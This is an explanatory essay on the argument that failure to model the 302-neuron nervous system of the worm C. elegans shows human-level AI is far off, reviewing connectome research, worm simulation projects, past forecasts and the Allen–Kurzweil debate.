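# Whether human-level general intelligence is far harder to understand than simple animal cognition, and what that implies for forecasting AI progress

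## The argument from the worm to human-level AI

The worm argument is that human-level artificial intelligence (AI) must be very far off, because scientists cannot yet explain or reproduce the nervous system of a worm one millimetre long. The worm is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, or *C. elegans*, a transparent nematode that the biologist Sydney Brenner chose as a laboratory animal in 1965 because it looked simple enough to understand. Its hermaphrodite form has 302 neurons, which vary so little between worms that biologists can name each one. In 1986 Brenner's group published a nearly complete map of the connections between them, the first for any animal.

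Forty years later nobody has a complete working model of the worm. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) counts about ten wiring diagrams of whole worm nervous systems. It also describes models that reproduce particular behaviours, but the best recordings of living worms still capture only about half of the neurons at once. A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons. If the worm's 302 are still too many to model fully, it is natural to suspect that anyone who expects human-level AI soon has badly misjudged the problem.

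Human-level general intelligence is the ability to learn and do nearly every intellectual task that people can do. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, ideally given as a probability distribution. The worm argument is an argument for long timelines.

### The premises

Written out, it goes like this:

1. We do not understand the worm's nervous system.
2. Human intelligence is far harder to understand than the worm's nervous system.
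3. Building human-level AI requires understanding human intelligence.
4. So human-level AI is far off.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. They show at most that nobody can build human-level AI today. To conclude that it is far off, one must also assume that scientists have to understand simple systems like the worm before they can understand complicated ones like humans, and that progress in understanding will stay about as slow as it has been so far.

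Different evidence bears on each line of the argument. Models of the worm and the fruit fly test premise 1, because they show how much of an animal's behaviour a wiring diagram can reproduce. The ranking in premise 2 is less secure than it looks, because it is hard to determine how some small circuits work even when their function is obvious, and adult reasoning is often easier to reproduce in machines than the perception and movement that animals manage without effort (Moravec's paradox). Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are the most direct test of whether people must understand intelligence to build it. The evidence relevant to the conclusion includes forecasts that use the brain's computing power as a benchmark, and the record of how well experts judged the difficulty of flight, nuclear fission and protein folding before anyone had a method that worked.

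### What the map of the worm leaves out

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends a signal on when they add up to enough. Neurons act on one another at junctions called synapses. At a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases a substance that makes the receiving cell more or less active. At an electrical synapse, or gap junction, current flows directly between the cells. A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons. To make one, a laboratory preserves dead tissue, cuts it into very thin slices, images each slice with an electron microscope and traces every cell from one slice to the next.

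Dead tissue shows where the connections are but very little about what they do. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, a 2025 essay by a researcher who works on the problem, lists what is missing: the strength (or "weight") of each synapse, the threshold at which each neuron fires, and the electrical properties of each cell's membrane. Several of these change as the animal learns. Connectomes also usually don't show whether activity in one cell raises or lowers activity in the next (the "sign" of the connection). So the complete wiring diagram we have had since 1986 isn't enough to work out how the worm's nervous system behaves, just as an engineer couldn't work out what a circuit does from a diagram that showed every wire but no component values.

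Neuroscientists distinguish two standards of success for a brain model, simulation and emulation. A simulation matches a system's outward behaviour but need not reproduce its internal causes, whereas an emulation matches the behaviour by reproducing those causes at a chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) formalise the distinction in *Whole Brain Emulation*. Let a brain have a state $x(t)$ that changes under inputs $I$ by a rule $f$, so that $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$, and produces outputs $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A model has its own state $X$, update rule $F$ and output rule $G$. The model simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It also emulates the brain if $F$ is the same rule as $f$, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

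Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences in the starting state grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. Under those conditions, no model could predict every turn of a particular worm. They suggest a softer standard, which a model meets if its errors are smaller than the noise already present in the brain, so that its behaviour is something the real animal might have done. By that standard, "we can't predict what the worm will do" means that we can't reproduce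 the range and pattern of its behaviour, and existing models still fall well short of that.

Human-level AI, however, only has to do the tasks that people do. It does not have to match the outputs of any particular brain, let alone the causes inside one.

### Three senses of "understand"

Much of the argument's appeal comes from reading "understand" differently in premises 1 and 3. Understanding a system can mean predicting what it does, explaining how it does it, or building something that does the same.

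Katz (2012), in *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*, introduces an interview with the linguist Noam Chomsky by describing the neuroscientist David Marr's view that one can understand a complex biological system at three levels. The computational level describes the task in terms of its input and desired output. The algorithmic level describes a procedure that gets from one to the other, and the implementation level describes how cells and tissue carry out the procedure. For a worm crawling towards food, the task is to turn smells into movements that bring the food closer. One possible algorithm is to change direction more often whenever the smell gets weaker. The implementation is the neurons and muscles that do this. A connectome gives information about the implementation, and one can have a great deal of this information without knowing the algorithm. An engineer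 could also program the same algorithm into a wheeled robot without studying neurons.

In the interview, Chomsky distinguishes predicting from explaining, which he calls two different concepts of success. He imagines somebody abolishing the physics department and feeding endless video of the view outside a window into a huge computer. Statistical analysis might predict what will happen outside better than physicists ever could, but it would explain nothing about why it happens.

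It may also be possible to build a brain without being able to explain it. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulating a brain would require a complete database of its low-level parts, plus the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, and that one could have all of this without any insight into how the parts produce intelligence. The worm is the obvious place to test this hypothesis, but its database is so far incomplete, so the test hasn't really happened.

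No single meaning of "understand" makes all of the premises look strong together. Premise 1 is strongest if "understand" means predicting what the worm will do or building a copy of it, since scientists can't fully do either. If it means "know enough to build", premise 3 is trivially true, but premise 2 must then mean that learning how to build a generally intelligent machine is harder than learning how to copy a worm, and forty years of trouble with copying worms are little evidence about that. If it means "explain", premise 3 becomes a substantive claim about how engineering works that could easily be false.

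### Koch, Tononi and Chomsky

The scientists who brought up the worm mostly drew narrower conclusions from it. In *Can Machines Be Conscious?* (2008), for example, Koch and Tononi considered making a conscious machine either by copying the mammalian brain or by evolving a machine. Both were neuroscientists who worked with detailed computer simulations of the cortex. The worm made them pessimistic about copying. Microscopists had mapped its roughly 6,000 chemical synapses in 1986, but more than two decades later there was "still no working model" of how the system functions. A human brain has a couple of hundred trillion synapses whose strengths constantly change, and a model of it would have millions of parameters with only vaguely known values. Koch and Tononi did not expect consciousness to emerge from such a simulation in the foreseeable future.

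They then recommended the other route, which they found more plausible. It would start with a simplified, "mammal-like architecture" and evolve it into a conscious entity. They expected that thinking about how to build such a machine would shed light on human consciousness. This is close to the reverse of premise 3, because the explanation would come during or after the building. They were also aiming for consciousness rather than human-level intelligence. They argued that consciousness doesn't require language, memory or self-reflection, though their proposed test for it, describing what is going on in a picture, does demand a good deal of intelligence.

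Chomsky mentioned the worm in passing in 2012, when Katz asked him whether a wiring diagram is the right level at which to study a brain. He answered that even with this minuscule animal, whose wiring we know, you can't predict what it is going to do, "Maybe because you're looking in the wrong place." They were discussing a criticism of neuroscience by the cognitive scientist Randy Gallistel, with which Chomsky sympathised. Gallistel argues that researchers should begin with the computations an animal performs, such as the path integration by which an ant keeps track of where it is, and then look in the brain for units that can read, write and address information. He thinks researchers who look only at the strengthening of synapses will never find such units. If Gallistel is right, the failure to predict the worm's behaviour is partly the result of a poor research strategy, and is a bad measure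 of how hard nervous systems would be to understand with a better one.

Chomsky held something like premise 2. In *Linguistics and Brain Science*, Chomsky (2000) describes understanding the human brain and the higher mental faculties as the most remote goal in the study of brains and behaviour, "probably by orders of magnitude". He also came close to premise 3 when he told Katz that early AI researchers had hoped to achieve things that required a real understanding of barely understood systems. His best-known remark on timing, recorded in *Noam Chomsky on AI* (Danaylov, 2013), is that we are "eons away" from designing a theory of being smart.

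In that sentence, Chomsky says that a theory is eons away. Just before it, he argues that a program is a theory in an odd notation and should be judged like any other theory, by whether it gives insight. He regarded the chess computer Deep Blue and the quiz-playing system Watson as little more than publicity, and by this test they fail however well they play. A machine that did everything people can do would also fail if nobody could explain it. So one can accept Chomsky's remark in full and still expect human-level AI next year. Danaylov invites a stronger reading by calling the singularity science fiction in his headline.

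### Kurzweil's critics

The singularity is the supposed moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to foresee. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expected it in about 2045 and thought people would upload their minds to computers. These predictions made him the favourite target of popular writers who knew about the worm.

Hartsfield's version of the argument, in *Attention Ray Kurzweil* (2013), is probably the closest to the one people now repeat. He asked how we can hope to conquer 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses "if we can't simulate 302 neurons and 5,000 synapses." He also explicitly assumed that science has to start at the simplest level and work its way up. On his figures, the human brain has about 330 million times as many neurons as the worm and 20 billion times as many synapses. Those ratios are a fair first indication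 of how much more work it would be to copy a human brain, but they don't measure how much work it would be to make a machine that can write a legal brief.

Hartsfield concluded that a comprehensive simulation of the human brain was not feasible in the near future: "So, no mind uploading yet." Indiana Public Media's *C. elegans Casts Doubt On Kurzweil's Impending Singularity* also targets digital immortality, and the task it describes as really hard is tracing all the connections of a human nervous system to make a functionally identical computer brain. But when a blogger reposted Hartsfield's article about three weeks after it came out, the introduction described it as poking serious holes in Kurzweil's "project to build a human-like artificial intelligence". The article contains no argument about AI that isn't a copy of a brain. The blogger extended its conclusion to human-like AI, which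 is easy to do without noticing because Kurzweil forecast both mind uploading and human-level AI and linked them.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that AI in general has to wait for brain science in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), part of an exchange in *Technology Review* that October. They were answering Kurzweil's claim that exponential progress in computing would deliver the singularity by 2045. They replied that faster hardware is not enough, because someone also has to write the software, and nobody can do that without a scientifically deep understanding of cognition. This last claim is premise 3 in almost the same words.

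They expect that understanding to come slowly because of what they named the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more and more specialised knowledge to describe it and must keep extending their theories in more complicated ways. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that understanding the neural structure of the human brain "is getting harder as we learn ...". Koch made a similar complaint in a 2013 review of Kurzweil's book *How to Create a Mind*, long extracts of which appear in Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year*. He wrote that data about the brain grow exponentially while understanding grows "sublinearly", and that basic questions about cortical circuits that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel posed in 1962 were still open fifty years later.

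AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lays out Allen's argument more fully than the one-line version does. The software for human-level AI could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from creating something equivalent from scratch, and Allen gives reasons to think each is unlikely by 2045. He doubts duplication because even a good scan is useless without knowledge of how the parts behave, which is also the problem with the worm. He doubts creation from scratch because AI research seemed far from its goal and, in his view, was not improving exponentially. Facts about worms or brains could not establish that last claim, which is about AI. AI Impacts also points out that slow progress and a long way to go are not enough to predict a date. That would require some measure of the distance and the speed, which Allen's essay does not give.

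Kurzweil replied on 19 October. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book whose title he was parodying. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, reproduces longer extracts containing his main argument. He took Allen to be saying that every structure in the brain is unique, and argued that such a design would need hundreds of trillions of bytes of information. Yet the design is in the genome, which he estimated supplies only tens of millions of bytes. He concluded that the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns, with something like a billion pattern-recognising units in the cortex, and that there is much less to understand than the number of synapses suggests.

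This argument is a decent reply to counting synapses, but it establishes less than Kurzweil wanted. A short description can be very hard to find, and hard to understand once found. The worm C. elegans shows that a compact genome doesn't necessarily make a brain easy to understand. Scientists sequenced its genome before any other animal's and also have its connectome, but they still have no complete model of the worm.

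Another of Kurzweil's points, made almost in passing, weakens Allen's case more. Much of AI, he wrote, had "progressed without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". He still wanted brain science as a source of methods that could speed up AI, and he denied ever proposing to simulate a whole brain without understanding how it processes information. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, went further and rejected premise 3 altogether, arguing that scanning lets us model and simulate systems we do not understand. The worm is fairly strong evidence against Cannon's argument, since the available scans haven't been enough to do this even for 302 neurons. It isn't evidence against Kurzweil's observation that AI researchers had been getting results without much insight into the brain.

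One can accept the complexity brake and still expect AI to change the world, as a later critic did. In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, Loeb (2015) compared neuroscience to astronomy, which enlarged the known universe faster than engineers improved their rockets. Each discovery about neurons, he argued, similarly puts the goal further away for anyone who wants to replicate real intelligence. Yet Loeb, a biomedical engineer, also thought that dense networks of crude "1950s style neurons" would probably make whole professions obsolete, even if nobody improved on them. He also held that we cannot anticipate how long it will take to replicate human intelligence, which is a reason to forecast a wide range of dates, with some probability on early ones as well as late ones.

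### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Recent writers have used the worm in more varied ways. The version closest to the old argument replaces the animal with a tiny piece of human tissue. In *Alchemy 2*, Beatty (2025) starts from the cubic millimetre of human brain that scientists had recently mapped, which took 1.4 petabytes to store as a static picture. A blogger who shared the essay summarized it as showing that we lack the mathematics to build real artificial general intelligence. But the 1.4 petabytes measures how much data it takes to image tissue finely enough to see synapses. A photograph of a pocket calculator at the same resolution would also take up far more memory than a program that adds.

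The 2026 blog post *From Connectomics to AGI* treats the brain as a blueprint for AI. It presents OpenWorm, a project to model *C. elegans* with its body and surroundings, as a possible step towards machines that learn from physical feedback. Someone who holds this view and is optimistic about AI would still have reason to worry about slow progress in modelling the worm.

*The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, an essay from 2025, compares the worm with modern AI. Its author, who raised thousands of worms as a graduate student, uses chatbots for work and is confused that they are already pretty good when "nobody can build an algorithm that works like a worm". That is a demanding standard, since a worm remembers what has made it sick, makes decisions and invents new behaviours. A 2024 model from Beijing covers 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, can only zigzag forward and does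 not learn. The essay draws no timeline from this, but anyone who accepted premise 3 and assumed that simple systems come first would not have expected engineers to build something that converses while the worm was still unsolved.

Asterisk's essay attributes the failure to solve the worm so far to a lack of tools and data. When the earlier attempts stalled, around 2013, researchers could measure a neuron's electrical properties only by placing electrodes on it by hand, and a skilled experimenter could manage about three neurons at a time. Microscopes and fluorescent proteins that show activity across the whole worm brain came later, and laboratories have yet to collect the recordings from thousands of animals that a good model would need. The essay argues that the problem is now solvable. If so, the forty years of work on the worm mostly reflect the wait for better instruments, and they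 are poor evidence of how hard even a simple mind is to understand.

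## The nematode worm: forty years of trying to model 302 neurons

### The 1986 map

Brenner's group took about fifteen years to make the map it published in 1986. John White and his colleagues tried to trace the neurons with a computer, but its 64 kilobytes of memory were too little, so they followed each cell from slice to slice with coloured pens on printed micrographs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the map shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles.

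The map had gaps and combined pieces of five animals, including a larva and a male, so researchers spent part of the forty years finishing it. In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, Varshney and colleagues (2009) reported a near-complete version and pointed out that earlier whole-worm diagrams had assumed, without justification, that a few reconstructed neurons could stand in for others. Ten years later another team published fuller maps of both sexes, with 302 neurons in the hermaphrodite and 385 in the male. In The Scientist's *Biologists Create New Maps of Caenorhabditis elegans Neurons*, team member Scott Emmons says of the older work, "We just had fragments of the worm's wiring."

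Varshney and colleagues thought a wiring diagram was probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but might not be sufficient. A circuit of two neurons is enough to show why it might be insufficient.

### One wiring diagram, several circuits

Suppose neuron A has a synapse onto neuron B, and B has one onto A. Each neuron is either on (1) or off (0), and they update one after the other. If $a$ and $b$ are their states, A follows the rule

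$$a = 1 \text{ if } w_{BA}\,b + I_A > \theta, \text{ and } a = 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $w_{BA}$ is the strength of the synapse from B to A, $I_A$ is any input from elsewhere, and $\theta$ is the threshold, say 0.5. B follows the same rule with the letters swapped.

If both synapses are excitatory, with weights of +1, and both neurons start off, a brief outside input of 1 switches A on. B now receives 1 from A, which is above the threshold, so B switches on too. When the outside input ends, each neuron still receives 1 from the other, so both stay on. The pair works as a latch, which stores the fact that an input occurred.

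If both weights are instead −1 and both neurons get a steady input of 1, whichever neuron updates first turns on, because nothing is inhibiting it. The other then receives 1 − 1 = 0 and stays off, so it can't inhibit the first. The same wiring now keeps only one neuron on, which an animal could use to choose between crawling forwards and crawling backwards.

If A excites B while B inhibits A, and only A gets the steady input, the pair never settles. A comes on and switches B on, B switches A off, B loses its input and goes off, and the cycle starts again. The circuit's behavior depends on thresholds as well as the signs of the connections. If $\theta$ in the latch is 1.5, even a very strong pulse to A has no lasting effect, because the 1 that A sends is too weak to switch B on.

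In each of these cases, an electron microscope would show two neurons connected in both directions. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), a study of the fruit fly larva, states the general rule that networks with identical wiring but different cellular properties can produce different activity.

### Signs, strengths and signals outside the wires

Even the signs of the worm's connections are largely uncertain. Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, used a database that predicts the signs of 1,740 chemical connections and lists another 1,864 as unknown or complex. The predictions are based on gene expression and neurotransmitters, not on measurements of what one cell does to another. If each of the 1,864 were simply positive or negative, there would be $2^{1864}$,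 or about $10^{561}$, ways to assign them. Many of these would behave alike and biology surely rules out many others, but a modeller still has to handle the unknown signs somehow. Churchland and colleagues assigned them at random, keeping the share of negative signs at 24%, and repeated this with new random choices.

Modellers often use the number of contacts between two cells as a rough substitute for the strength of their connection. Reviewers of *Dimorphic neural network architecture prioritizes sexual-related behaviors in male Caenorhabditis elegans* objected that one strong synapse may have a greater effect than several weak ones, and that a cluster of synapses may be stronger than the same number scattered.

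The on-off neurons in the worked example are also too simple for this animal. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, biologists think that only a few of the worm's neurons fire all-or-nothing pulses. The motor neurons, for example, seem to pass on graded signals, which rise and fall smoothly. Modeling such a cell requires knowledge of its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through its membrane, and experimenters have measured only a small subset of them.

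Neurons also signal outside the wiring by releasing neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can drift to cells with which the neurons have no synapse. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides and around 150 receptors, and biologists have identified 461 matching pairs. In a "wireless" connectome that researchers drew up from this kind of data in 2023, the average neuron had more neuropeptide links than synaptic ones, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. Some neuropeptides act within seconds and others over hours.

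Worms can also learn, for instance, that a certain temperature means food, and then seek out that temperature. The blogger Jeff Kaufman argued in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014) that since worms do this without growing new neurons or connections, they must be changing the strengths of their existing connections. A map without those strengths therefore leaves out whatever distinguishes a trained worm from an untrained one.

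### Attempts to build a working worm

Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published a model of how the worm crawls in 1991. Two groups announced more ambitious plans later in the decade. NemaSys, at the University of Oregon, was to include the body, every neuron, every synapse and all the senses. The Perfect C. elegans Project released an initial report in 1998. When Kaufman looked for results in 2011, he found no published NemaSys simulation and nothing further from the other group. We can learn little from these two projects about how hard the worm is to model, since neither got far enough to run into the difficulties.

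A team at Hiroshima University got further in about 2004, building a simulated worm that backed away when poked on the head. They knew the worm's wiring but not its connection weights, so they used a machine-learning algorithm to search for weights that would produce the right response. Kaufman called this step "kind of cheating" in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011). Many different sets of weights will make a model back away from a poke, and the search need not have found the worm's own. Reproducing this one reflex therefore doesn't ensure that the model would reproduce the worm's other behaviours.

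OpenWorm grew out of a New Year's resolution to simulate the whole worm brain, which the engineer Giovanni Idili posted on Twitter on 1 January 2010. Stephen Larson, then a graduate student in neuroscience, saw it, and by early 2011 the two had a volunteer team. The team models the worm's ion channels, cells, muscles and body in linked open-source programs, and checks the output against films of real worms and recordings of their neurons. Where nobody has measured one of the worm's ion channels, the team uses values from related channels in other animals. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals run from the neurons to the body but not back, so the simulated worm can crawl but can't yet learn or find its way by smell. Larson told CNN in 2015 that the project was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to its goal.

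News reports have sometimes claimed much more success. In 2014, a robot with a controller based on the worm's connectome prompted a claim that scientists had uploaded a worm's mind. As far as Kaufman could tell, the robot's programmer had set every weight to +1 or −1. Kaufman proposed a harder test, in which researchers would train two groups of worms to respond to a stimulus in opposite ways, scan both groups, and check whether the simulated worms kept the difference. Nobody could run this test then because the weights couldn't be read from a real worm.

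The most detailed recent model is Beijing's BAAIWorm (2024). *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* (2026) reports that it has 15 sensory neurons, 41 interneurons (which link other neurons) and 80 motor neurons, connected by 1,115 chemical synapses and 786 gap junctions. The model gives each neuron a realistic shape and includes fourteen families of ion channel. It sits in a simulated body and surroundings and exchanges information with them. Despite this detail, it only crawls forward in a zigzag.

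### Dalrymple's and Kaufman's forecasts

David Dalrymple thought modellers should collect the missing data from living worms before trying to simulate them, and he started a project called Nemaload at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to do this. He planned to use optogenetics, a technique that genetically alters neurons so that an experimenter can switch them on or off with light. An automated system would disturb single neurons thousands of times, record how the rest of the network responded, and use a statistical model to select each new disturbance.

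In 2011 Dalrymple described the plan in comments on a post by Kaufman on the forum LessWrong and said he expected to finish in two or three years. When another reader asked for predictions precise enough to register, Dalrymple gave a 76% chance that "a complete functional simulation" of the worm's nervous system would exist by 8 June 2014, and a 99.8% chance by 1 January 2020. He left the project in 2012, and no such simulation existed by either date.

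Dalrymple's estimate of 99.8% left a 0.2% chance that he was wrong. He assigned 0.04% to an event that would disrupt neuroscience and 0.16% to the problem being so hard that it would take eight years. He granted that he was probably committing the planning fallacy, underestimating how long his own project would take, but kept the number. He was right about the science and had explained clearly why the connectome wasn't enough, but he badly misjudged how fast he could get the measurements.

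Kaufman is often cited as the pessimist in this exchange, because he wrote that whole brain emulation was "probably hundreds of years" away. He meant emulation of people. For the worm he expected a simulation in about ten years, which also turned out to be too optimistic. His arithmetic was simple. People had worked on the worm for 15 years and would need 10 more. A human would take perhaps 100 times as much discovery and innovation, but early success might attract ten times the effort:

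$$\frac{100}{10} \times (15 + 10) = 250 \text{ years.}$$

By this formula, every extra year spent on the worm adds ten years for humans. The result depends almost entirely on the factor of 100, which Kaufman admitted was a guess with very wide error bars. His reasons for it were that worms are transparent, chemicals reach all their cells at once, and they don't learn very much. A commenter replied that the Human Genome Project had also looked hopeless at its initial pace, because most of the work lay in developing the right methods. On that view, the first nervous system would take by far the longest, and multiplying that time by 100 would be a mistake.

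### What recordings of living worms have shown

The data that Dalrymple wanted have begun to arrive, about a decade late. Most come from calcium imaging, which uses a protein that glows when calcium enters an active neuron. In 2021 biologists added a colour code that lets them identify each glowing neuron. Researchers could then compare whole-brain activity with the wiring diagram, and they found no correlation. Eviatar Yemini, who led the 2021 work, recalls that some colleagues couldn't believe the result.

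Steven Flavell's laboratory at MIT published an atlas in 2023 that links neurons to behaviour. According to Scientific American, the team followed more than 150 neurons, about half of the worm's total and nearly all of those in its head, while dozens of worms wriggled, fed and reacted to their surroundings. Zanichelli and colleagues count about 60 animals, recorded for 16 minutes each at 1.7 images per second. The recordings total less than 17 hours.

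Recordings of this kind can lead to explanations of behaviour. Neuroscience News' *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns* describes a study that tracked nearly every neuron in the head as worms moved towards or away from odours. The researchers found that the worm detects the smell, sets the angle of its next turn, backs up and then carries out the turn, rather than just changing direction when the smell gets weaker. A chemical called tyramine coordinates the sequence. This gives us part of the worm's algorithm, and some of the cells and chemistry that implement it, without a model of the worm's other behaviour.

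Correlations in such recordings don't reveal causes. If A and B always light up together, A may drive B, B may drive A, or a third cell may drive both. To find out, researchers can switch on A and watch B. Randi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, did this for 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head. They stimulated one neuron at a time with light and recorded the sign, strength and timing of the responses in other neurons. Counting A to B and B to A separately, the atlas covers two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head and about a quarter of the 90,902 (302 × 301) in the whole worm. The work took seven years from conception to completion and nearly 10,000 stimulations, according to Neuroscience News' *Decoding Brain Signals*. The atlas averages data from 113 worms.

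Directly connected neurons were likely to respond to each other, and responses became rarer the more synapses separated two cells. But a model based on the connectome failed to reproduce how signals spread, and some neurons responded to cells they had no anatomical link to. In pairs that looked like candidates for signalling outside synapses, responses fell in mutant worms that couldn't release neuropeptides. This is good evidence that neuropeptides had carried the signal.

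Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton, which made the atlas, followed it with two comparisons that The Transmitter reported in 2025. Sophie Dvali and colleagues found that the wiring diagram and the signalling map mostly don't share their broad organisation. Groups of neurons that are densely wired together are usually different from groups that respond together, except in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. The best-connected cells also mostly differ between the two maps, though AVEL and AVER, two neurons involved in backward crawling, are hubs in both.

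Matthew Creamer and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They trained a model on part of the atlas and had it predict the rest, allowing signals to travel only along anatomical connections. It predicted responses between connected cells and between cells with no direct synapse, apparently because signals take indirect routes through several neurons. Models with no anatomical constraint or with a scrambled connectome did poorly. So the wiring does carry information about activity, though extracting it took a large set of causal measurements. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, noted that the source of the causality remains hidden inside the model. Creamer's team can predict responses they haven't measured but can't yet say which pathway produces each one.

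Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, points out that modellers comparing real and scrambled wiring often tune the unknown physiology until the model with real wiring works, then use the same settings for the scrambled version, so it is bound to do worse. Liu worked with fly circuits, but the warning also applies to worms. In a fair comparison, modellers tune each network separately and keep the settings within the range that independent measurements allow.

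In 2026, Churchland and colleagues tested whether the worm's wiring is good for computation in general. They turned 297 of its neurons into a reservoir computer, in which a fixed network receives a signal and a simple trained readout interprets the network's activity. They then altered the connections, signs and strengths and ran each version under 96 combinations of settings. They measured, among other things, how well the readout could recover inputs from up to 30 steps earlier. Versions with higher scores tended to be more sensitive to the settings and more easily influenced by old inputs that should have faded. The worm's actual wiring was consistently among the more stable versions, so one wouldn't expect it to get the top scores. Some of this effect comes from the method, because the experimenters rescaled every network to a common standard, which amplified some much more than others.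 A worm also doesn't need a general-purpose computer, and the experiment didn't test whether the wiring suits what a worm does.

Artificial neural networks can also predict the worm's neural activity without a wiring diagram. Quilee Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms, trained networks on the first half of each recording and tested them on the second. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best of these networks forecast activity for up to about 20 seconds. The networks had no information about what the worm was sensing or doing, and their forecasts become less accurate over longer periods.

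### Worm models in late 2026

No one has yet built a complete working model of the worm. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as an impressive simulation of a restricted circuit for sensing and crawling, but warns against treating it as a digital twin of the whole nervous system. Newer work mostly uses partial models for other purposes. For example, *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) moves models of small worm circuits onto a neuromorphic chip, whose hardware imitates networks of neurons.

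The robot study that gave BAAIWorm's neuron counts uses the model as the core of a controller for a robot that handles objects. One trained network converts camera images into currents for the 15 sensory neurons, and another converts the voltages of the 80 motor neurons into movements. The core's synaptic weights are fixed, so only these two networks learn the task. We would therefore learn little about how a worm works from the robot's success. *The digital sphinx*, which describes a worm connectome attached to a simulated fly body, gives a similar warning.

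Prediction has come further. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) describes a learned model that uses recorded neural activity to predict how the worm's body will bend and move. The model can also predict neural activity from body shape. But each experiment records only some of the neurons, so the researchers had to simplify the neural part and couldn't model every cell.

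Premise 1 of the worm argument, that we don't understand the worm's nervous system, is therefore true in late 2026, though how true depends on what "understand" means. Researchers can predict neural activity over tens of seconds and explain several behaviours in terms of particular neurons, but they can't build a worm that does most of what worms do.

### Why it has taken so long

Some of the difficulty comes from the worm itself. Its synapses are complicated, with about half as many kinds of protein on the receiving side as a mammal's. Genetically identical worms differ in some of their connections, and their neurons can respond differently to the same stimulation. Nobody knows yet which of these details a model can ignore. A nervous system with few neurons is easier to map, but each neuron may still be very hard to model.

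This point complicates the worm argument. If most of the difficulty lies inside individual cells, it doesn't grow in proportion to their number. One of Kaufman's commenters argued that researchers would then emulate a worm only when they were already close to emulating larger brains. In 2011 the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth went further, telling Kaufman that a well-characterised piece of mammalian brain, such as the retina, might be far easier to emulate than the worm. Larson disagreed, replying that biologists had no connectome of the retina and still argued about its cell types, whereas every cell in the worm has a name. The dispute is at least a reason to doubt that research must proceed from small brains to large ones.

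Missing measurements explain more of the delay. David Hall, who helped collect the original connectome data, advised against simulating the worm with the existing datasets because physiologists knew so little about how its neurons and synapses work. Modellers were waiting for instruments that could record more than a few neurons at once, not for more computing power. When the recordings came, laboratories had collected them in different ways. Simeon, Kashyap and colleagues (2024), in *Homogenized C. elegans Neural Activity and Connectivity Data*, had to convert them to a common format before anyone could analyse them together. The data on wiring, molecules and activity also usually come from different worms.

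The best evidence for this explanation is that progress followed when better data arrived. Leifer's group published the signal atlas in 2023, and within about two years Creamer and colleagues had used it to build a model that predicts unseen responses. The claim that the tools are finally ready still calls for caution, because Dalrymple said much the same about optogenetics in 2011. The difference now is that experimenters have stimulated most of the neurons in the worm's head one by one, though it took seven years.

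Very few people have worked on the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, across all species, and that including related work in neuroscience, hardware and software would probably bring the total to no more than 5,000. Dalrymple later wrote that with $1 million he wouldn't have had to cancel Nemaload when he did (quoted in *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, 2021). Larson complained that funders hardly supported measuring synaptic signs, although methods existed.

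The people who say this mostly need the money, and money alone doesn't solve the problem. The European Union committed about 1 billion euros to the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 and didn't reach its goal of simulating the human brain. But almost none of the necessary data on the human brain existed when that project started. The worm is tractable, but the projects to model it had almost no budget. It's hard to find a project that had both a tractable animal and a large budget.

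The force of the worm argument depends on which explanation is right. If the worm is intrinsically hard to model, premise 1 reflects something fundamental about nervous systems, and copying a human brain will probably be very hard too. If measurement was the obstacle, premise 1 is true mainly because researchers couldn't collect the data they needed. Progress would then be slow until the right instrument arrived and fast afterwards, so extrapolating from the slow period would give dates that are too late. If the obstacle was money, calendar years are the wrong measure of difficulty, because a few dozen people working for a decade is a small effort compared with what industry puts into AI.

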